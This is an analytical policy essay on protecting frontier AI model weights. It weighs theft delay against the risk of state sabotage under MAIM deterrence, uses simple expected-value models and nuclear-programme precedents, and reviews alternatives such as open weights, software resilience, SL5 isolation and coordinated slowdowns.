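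MAIM has mixed implications for protecting weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups, which requires good security. But between great powers, the threat of sabotage works only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI development against sabotage in ways that would look like a drastic escalation.

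The moderate protections of RAND's SL3 fit this advice fairly well, but SL5 fits it much less well because its completely isolated network would shut out the spies and saboteurs that MAIM depends on. A company could in principle let inspectors see what it is training without letting anyone copy the weights, but governments haven't agreed on how such inspections would work.

### Could a rival see what it is supposed to stop?

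Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress may depend as much on new algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data as on visible hardware. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised by DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025.

If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. The United States might also miss a real breakthrough. Each government may then consider attacking early because it expects the other to do the same.

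Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has announced it will sabotage threatening projects has more reason to act on a false alarm. The inspections and regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help only if both sides accepted them.

A rival with spies inside the leading company would have a good idea of what the company could do, and tighter security might remove them. Delaying theft therefore has a less obvious drawback, since the rival could lose evidence that might have reassured it as well as the chance to copy the model. As AI Frontiers points out, though, a company can't easily tell a spy who is only watching from one who is preparing a theft.

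### Who did it, and how would the victim respond?

A state can't expect to hide a nuclear missile launch, because satellites detect it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible for other kinds of attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a small example from July 2026, when attackers used a system of up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used.

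In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails partly because sabotage is harder to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a project can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But uncertainty about the culprit makes sabotage less risky for the attacker and could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

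The number of targets is another difficulty. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and several more developers in allied countries. A state that disabled one developer might only help the next. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, argues that MAIM's basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

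Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and they depend on a fragile supply of chips that a powerful state could block for months or years. But such a blockade would hurt the whole world economy and would hardly count as limited sabotage.

In the earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. They argue that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend resources on protection.

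### When would sabotage pay?

A simple inequality shows how theft and sabotage interact. Sabotage pays when:

*s* × *L* × (1 − *t*) > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *L* is the rival's loss if it falls behind, *t* is the chance that theft would restore parity, and *C* is the rival's loss from retaliation. The factor 1 − *t* is there because sabotage prevents a loss only if theft would have failed.

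Suppose that *L* is 100, *s* is 0.5 and *C* is 30. If theft has a 60 percent chance of restoring parity, sabotage has an expected benefit of 20, which is less than its cost of 30. If better security cuts that chance to 10 percent, the benefit rises to 45, which exceeds the cost. With these numbers, the rival gains from sabotage when the chance that theft restores parity is below 40 percent.

If the same security measures also reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 20 percent, the benefit drops to 18 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The result depends on which measures a company chooses. An upload limit slows theft but does not stop an intruder from corrupting a training run, while removing the intruder prevents both. Keeping extra copies of the weights in other data centres makes the model harder to destroy but easier to steal.

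A rival might also consider a missile strike on the data centre. The table shows the expected benefit of each kind of attack minus its cost. It adds the missile strike, with a 90 percent chance of success and a retaliation cost of 70.

| Chance that theft restores parity | Chance that cyber sabotage succeeds | Cyber sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −10 | −34 |
| 10% | 50% | +15 | +11 |
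| 10% | 20% | −12 | +11 |

In the middle row, the rival prefers cyber sabotage. In the bottom row, the company has protected itself against hackers, and only the missile strike is still worthwhile for the rival. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

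The missile strike in the bottom row is not worthwhile for the attacker if the harm from retaliation would exceed 81. Between two states with nuclear weapons, it could easily exceed that, since a strike on the other's territory might start a war worse than falling behind. So the strike is a danger mainly if the attacker expects a mild response, or if it sees a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, which would put *L* far above 100.

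Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour protection. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient, an approach inspired by measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If an industry can absorb an attack and keep working, *s* is low for missile strikes as well as for hacking.

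Attribution matters as much as the ease of theft in this example. If the victim could identify a saboteur only half the time, the expected cost of cyber sabotage would fall to 15, and the rival would gain from sabotage in every row of the table, including the top one, where theft is easy. Better methods for tracing attacks would therefore reduce the danger of sabotage without making theft easier.

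The inequality also assumes that successful sabotage prevents the whole loss. If sabotage only delayed the leader and so prevented half the loss, the expected benefit in the middle row would be 22.5, again less than the cost. The same would be true if the rival had half as much to lose because it expected to catch up fairly soon through its own research.

### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

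States have attacked each other's weapons projects before. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would give Iraq an atomic bomb. Conditions favoured an attack because the reactor was a single target and Iraq could do little in return, since it had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed it but may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme, while forcing Iraq to take a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Sabotaging an American AI company might likewise prompt the US government to take over the company's work and hide it.

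Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, became public in 2010. The malware made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had kept the control systems at its Natanz plant separate from the internet, but the malware could spread on removable drives. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

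The Stuxnet attack didn't lead to a war, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. That suggests that covert sabotage can have fairly minor consequences for the attacker and that isolating a network doesn't rule it out. A delay of a few months mattered little to a nuclear programme that had been running for years, but it could cancel most of a five-month lead in AI.

Neither case shows that blocking theft leads to sabotage. Israel and the United States were far ahead of the countries they attacked and had nothing to gain by stealing their technology, so *t* in the inequality was zero from the start. In the argument about AI, the state that is behind attacks the leader. Iraq did this in February 1991 when it fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor, but the two countries were already in open conflict and the missiles did no serious damage.

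Recent Chinese hacking gives another reason to doubt that theft and sabotage are simple substitutes. Volt Typhoon prepared to disrupt American utilities while other Chinese groups were stealing data from American companies. A state with large intelligence services can do both at once, and the access it gains for one may serve the other, in which case a company left open to theft is also open to sabotage.

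### A theft can start a crisis too

Theft may itself lead to sabotage if the victim retaliates, although the argument treats theft as the peaceful option. In AI 2027, the attack comes from the United States, which is ahead in the AI race. A monitoring system at OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 as it happens, the company tells the White House, and the president responds by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI project.

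In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to one heavily protected site, cut off from outside networks and divided internally. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. In mid-2026, months before it stole Agent-2, China had discussed blockading or invading the island to neutralise the West's advantage in chips.

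The scenario is fiction, and governments have usually reacted more mildly when they discovered spying. After Russian hackers broke into US agencies through SolarWinds, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. The theft of a model that could decide the balance of power might provoke a much stronger reaction, but nobody has seen a government respond to one.

A rough calculation can compare the risk of retaliation for theft with the risk of attack by a rival that cannot steal. Suppose that weak security gives a rival a 60 percent chance of stealing a decisive model, that the victim discovers half of successful thefts, and that a quarter of those discoveries lead to retaliatory sabotage. The chance of retaliatory sabotage is then 7.5 percent. If strong security cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the chance of retaliatory sabotage falls to about 1 percent. Strong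 security would then increase the overall danger only if it raised the chance that the rival attacks by more than six percentage points.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and strong security also makes the victim more likely to notice a theft. But the example shows why the argument about sabotage can't be settled by looking only at the rival that fails to steal, because a country that leaves its models easy to steal accepts a different risk of conflict.

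### What Chinese officials say about American models

Public statements from Beijing show some concern about American frontier models but contain no threat to sabotage them. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen said such abilities posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, but he didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

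Chen's first concern was that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation at home. He also criticised American export controls and closed AI systems, and called AI an "international public good". These complaints fit the first step of the argument, since he evidently dislikes depending on technology that other countries control. But he was writing in a public journal, where a minister would be unlikely to discuss plans for theft or sabotage, and Martin notes that he did not mention China's own hacking.

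The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator published a new framework for governing AI that lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but a government that worries about losing control of its own AI systems has a reason to negotiate regardless of who is ahead.

On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

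An incident channel could help with the first of Fearon's two problems. If a training run failed at a Chinese data centre, officials could ask whether the United States had caused it before they retaliated. They would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. The channel would help much less with the commitment problem, because talking doesn't stop a state from breaking its promises once it has a decisive model. The two sides would also need inspections, or some other way to expose and punish a broken promise while the weaker side could still respond.

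The agreement also didn't end suspicions of spying, as the December reports about the CIA and FBI breaches showed. A breach of an AI company would be a harder test for the new channel, because the Americans might not know at first whether the intruders had come to copy a model, damage it, or only find out how advanced it was.

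## What do the critics propose instead of delay?

Critics of delaying theft disagree about what to do instead. Some would give the weights away, while others would assume that a state will steal them and prepare for the consequences. Others want to prevent the theft of a few very dangerous models outright, or want rivals to agree to slow down. Each proposal avoids some of the objections to delay, but most would take years to carry out, and a theft in the meantime would set them back.

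### Giving the weights away

Alec Muffett, a security specialist, expects protecting weights to matter less as models improve, whereas RAND expects it to matter more. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he compares weights to the source code of the Unix operating system, encryption, and copied music and films, all of which companies or governments tried and failed to control.

Muffett's main example is Unix. AT&T owned it, but universities needed the code for research, so the company let them have it under strict legal terms, which the universities largely ignored. Programmers copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years. Around 1995, Linux, a similar system whose code anyone could read and change, became good enough to replace Unix. The sellers of Unix tried to compete too late. Muffett concludes that a developer should give its technology away and stay ahead by improving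 it faster than anyone else.

This history gives more support to the objection that rivals catch up than to the claim that protection is pointless. People copied Unix for two decades without making it worthless, and it lost its position only when other programmers wrote a substitute. Weights are also easier to guard than Muffett's other examples. Anyone who understands an encryption method can write it down, and everyone who buys a record has a copy they can pass on. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, in files so large that IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible".

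A copied song also costs nothing to play, whereas a copied model needs chips. Muffett points out that people run models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. Such a computer can answer a hobbyist's few questions, but it can't run thousands of copies. The cost of chips is therefore an obstacle for most people who might copy a large model, but much less of one for states with their own data centres, which are the thieves that theft delay is mainly meant to stop.

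Muffett correctly predicted that openness would be a massive opportunity for countries such as China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and are easy to adapt. But the committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, openness has worked well for companies that follow a leader, but this doesn't show that it would work for the leader.

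Publishing the weights answers most of the objections to delay, because a rival has no reason to keep a foothold, wait or attack to get a file it can download. But publication gives up the whole lead, including the time defenders could use to repair their software, and it helps criminals as well as states. The case for openness is therefore strong only for models that can do little harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts it for those models, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*).

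### Planning for theft

A very different proposal comes from people who think the weights are worth protecting but don't believe anyone can protect them. One, who used to work in high-assurance security, rejects even Greenblatt's two-year target for a file in daily use and thinks RAND's list omits several standard espionage techniques. In this critic's experience, clients who wanted strong assurance often refused the only measures that would provide it, then installed something much weaker and called it equivalent.

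The critic would rather limit the harm after a theft, but doesn't claim to have a good answer. Security strong enough to stop an operation that a state treats as a top priority would practically shut a company down and leave frontier development to a less careful competitor. Companies may resist planning for theft, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

Even if this is right, it counts against permanent prevention much more than against delay. Suppose a company fails Greenblatt's test badly, and its weights have only a 10 percent chance of staying safe for two years. If the risk of theft is constant over time, the mean time to theft is still about ten months, and the company's expected lead over a rival that needs 24 months to catch up is about seven months. With a mean time to theft of three months, the expected lead would be less than three months.

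After a theft, the company can't take back the stolen file, but it can warn others. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would make developers of designated models report stolen weights to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The deadline helps only if the company notices the theft. If it took as long to notice as the average BRICKSTORM victim, the report would arrive 400 days after the break-in.

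Companies can also decide beforehand who may shut systems down during a theft. Shutdowns are expensive because idle chips earn nothing, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists lost computing time among the factors that complicate containment.

Governments could also threaten consequences for theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, with responses such as sanctions. They say the United States usually identifies who is behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it publicly. They also warn that naming AI models as strategic assets might advertise their value and their weakness.

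### Strengthening what a stolen model would attack

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for making computer systems more resilient to AI-assisted attacks. It criticizes limited releases and export controls, not the protection of weights as such. But its proposal also applies to theft, because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker whether they stole, downloaded or built their model.

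In June 2026, the Stimson Center expected an open model to have Mythos's dangerous abilities within a year. About two months later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. This strengthens the case for preparing early.

The difficulty is repairing flaws quickly enough, because the organisations that have to fix them already struggle with the number of reports they receive. Suppose a model reveals a flaw in many systems, and their owners repair a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The table gives the share of systems still vulnerable when an attacker obtains the model.

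| Attacker obtains the model after | Half repaired each month | A tenth repaired each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 90% |
| 5 months | 3% | 59% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% | 28% |

The first few months of delay are much more valuable when software can be repaired quickly. While hospitals can't update their software, most of that time is wasted, and money spent on guarding weights achieves less than it should.

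American policy has been inconsistent on this. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). But the Trump administration also proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. In November, Senate appropriators instead sought more money and protection for the agency's staff (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

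The objections about footholds and fast rivals don't apply to resilience, because it doesn't depend on keeping the model from anyone. But resilience helps much less if the stolen model is decisive. A state that steals a system that automates AI research can use it to overtake the leader without attacking any software, so repairing software doesn't prevent this.

### What SL5 would demand

For a model like that, some critics want security that would stop even a top-priority state operation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted requirements for a non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies. They mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. Its best model may be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers would pay, and if the company doesn't offer the model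 to customers, the model doesn't need an internet connection.

Under the draft, the company would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would be inside a single building and part of a larger network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there, so engineers couldn't try out new code next to the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data would work even if the other defences failed, and larger transfers would use encrypted drives. The rooms would have no wireless devices and would block stray radio signals. Two specially vetted people would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort.

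Some of this conflicts with how companies train models today. Training one model across several data centres might become impossible, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry updates between sites once a day on physical drives. Everything that enters from outside, including training data, would also need screening for hidden attacks, and nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. Current chips aren't ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their products can withstand physical attacks.

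Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although it says that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Their involvement is weak evidence against the claim that no company would accept such isolation. A company could also isolate only one internal model and serve customers from ordinary data centres, which would cost much less than isolating everything.

### How long would SL5 take, and who would pay?

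The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and be able to switch it on within six months. Gekker and colleagues think private investment could achieve SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. The timelines differ partly because the first is a goal and the second an estimate. Even the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the project, says that SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research unless something changes.

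Gekker and colleagues drew their priorities from interviews and a workshop with experts. One is a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations internally, so that no other machine had access to them. They suggest a target of less than 10 percent performance loss. Making such hardware resistant to attacks by a state could take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. The module wouldn't stop distillation through the model's answers.

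They also want much tougher security tests. No commercial firm can fully imitate a leading state, so testers would start with advantages such as an employee's password or detailed knowledge of the system. Several of the writers work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from their advice. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for any resulting bias.

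Companies have little reason to pay for SL5 themselves. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and reduces a company's expected losses by $500 million and everyone else's by $5 billion. The company would refuse it, but if the government paid the other $1.5 billion, the country would gain much more than it spent. Gekker and colleagues suggest direct funding, tax incentives, government contracts that reward good security, or equal requirements for every company. Equal requirements would ease companies' fear of falling behind competitors, at least those in the same country. Experts cited by UDN blame today's weak security on cost, competition and a lack of government involvement.

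### What Washington has done so far

The closest thing to a mandate applies to AI that the Pentagon buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the defence policy law for 2026 orders a security framework that covers model weights and that contractors will have to follow. Most other efforts are advisory. In July, Guo and Tomlinson published draft recommendations for NIST, the US standards agency, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). A House bill introduced in October would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation. Another, introduced in November, would require the government to review powerful models before release, but it would examine what a model can do rather than how well its developer guards it.

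Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and details of their defences. He warned that one theft by China could wipe out the American lead, as Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

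Full answers would be valuable because outsiders currently have to rely on leaks and redacted reports to judge the risk. Khanna may soon have more power to obtain those answers. Democrats won control of the House in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the new House keeps the committee, Khanna would be a natural choice to lead it.

### Slowing down together

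If rivals agreed to develop AI more slowly, a lead of a few months would matter less, because neither side could turn it into a decisive advantage before the other noticed. Companies would also have more time to improve security. If a company needs 30 months to reach SL4, and the decisive model is equally likely to arrive at any time between 6 and 30 months from now, the company is certain to be late. If every developer works at half speed, so that the model arrives between 12 and 60 months from now, the chance of being late falls to 38 percent.

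Khanna has also asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American companies in slowing development until safeguards could catch up, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. None replied by his deadline of 22 September. The next day, participants in a congressional hearing discussed a binding and verifiable agreement with China. Khanna then wrote to the three companies again, asking whether they would accept independent inspections and help develop ways to check compliance.

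Inspectors would have to know roughly how many advanced chips each side has, where the chips are, and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, though smuggling complicates it. Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify the location of its chips, Lau and colleagues report, which could be a first step. Inspectors would also have to check whether AI systems were designing their successors. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would require American companies to disclose such work and submit to audits, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

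Inspection visits are a security risk because a rival's inspectors might also be spies. Chips that can prove cryptographically what software they are running could allow some remote checks. Thiergart and colleagues want this feature for SL5, and Gekker and colleagues think secure weight modules could support international verification. Neither technology would reveal a data centre that a government had kept secret.

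A slower pace doesn't remove the objection about footholds, and in one way strengthens it, because a stolen model stays the latest one for longer.

### What would a theft in the meantime do?

Even a developer that favours openness needs time to find out whether a new model is safe to publish. If a state steals the model during testing, the developer can still withhold it from everyone else, but not from the state most able to misuse it.

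Of the critics' proposals, resilience depends on delay most directly, because defenders have to finish every repair before the attacker has the model. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the October bill, makes this case, saying that each month without a theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards" (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

SL5 depends on delaying theft until the enclaves are ready, and the two goals share some early steps. In 2024, RAND listed measures that companies could take within a year, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them. A company that skipped these measures while it waited for better chips could have the decisive model stolen before its enclave was ready.

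A side that agrees to slow down needs a lead as a safety margin. Suppose two sides agree to work at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. Each month, the cheating side gains half a month of full-speed research on the other. If inspectors take six months to notice, it gains three months. If the compliant side began with a lead of five months of research, it would still be ahead and could decide calmly how to respond. If a theft had already erased that lead, it would be three months behind when it discovered the violation.
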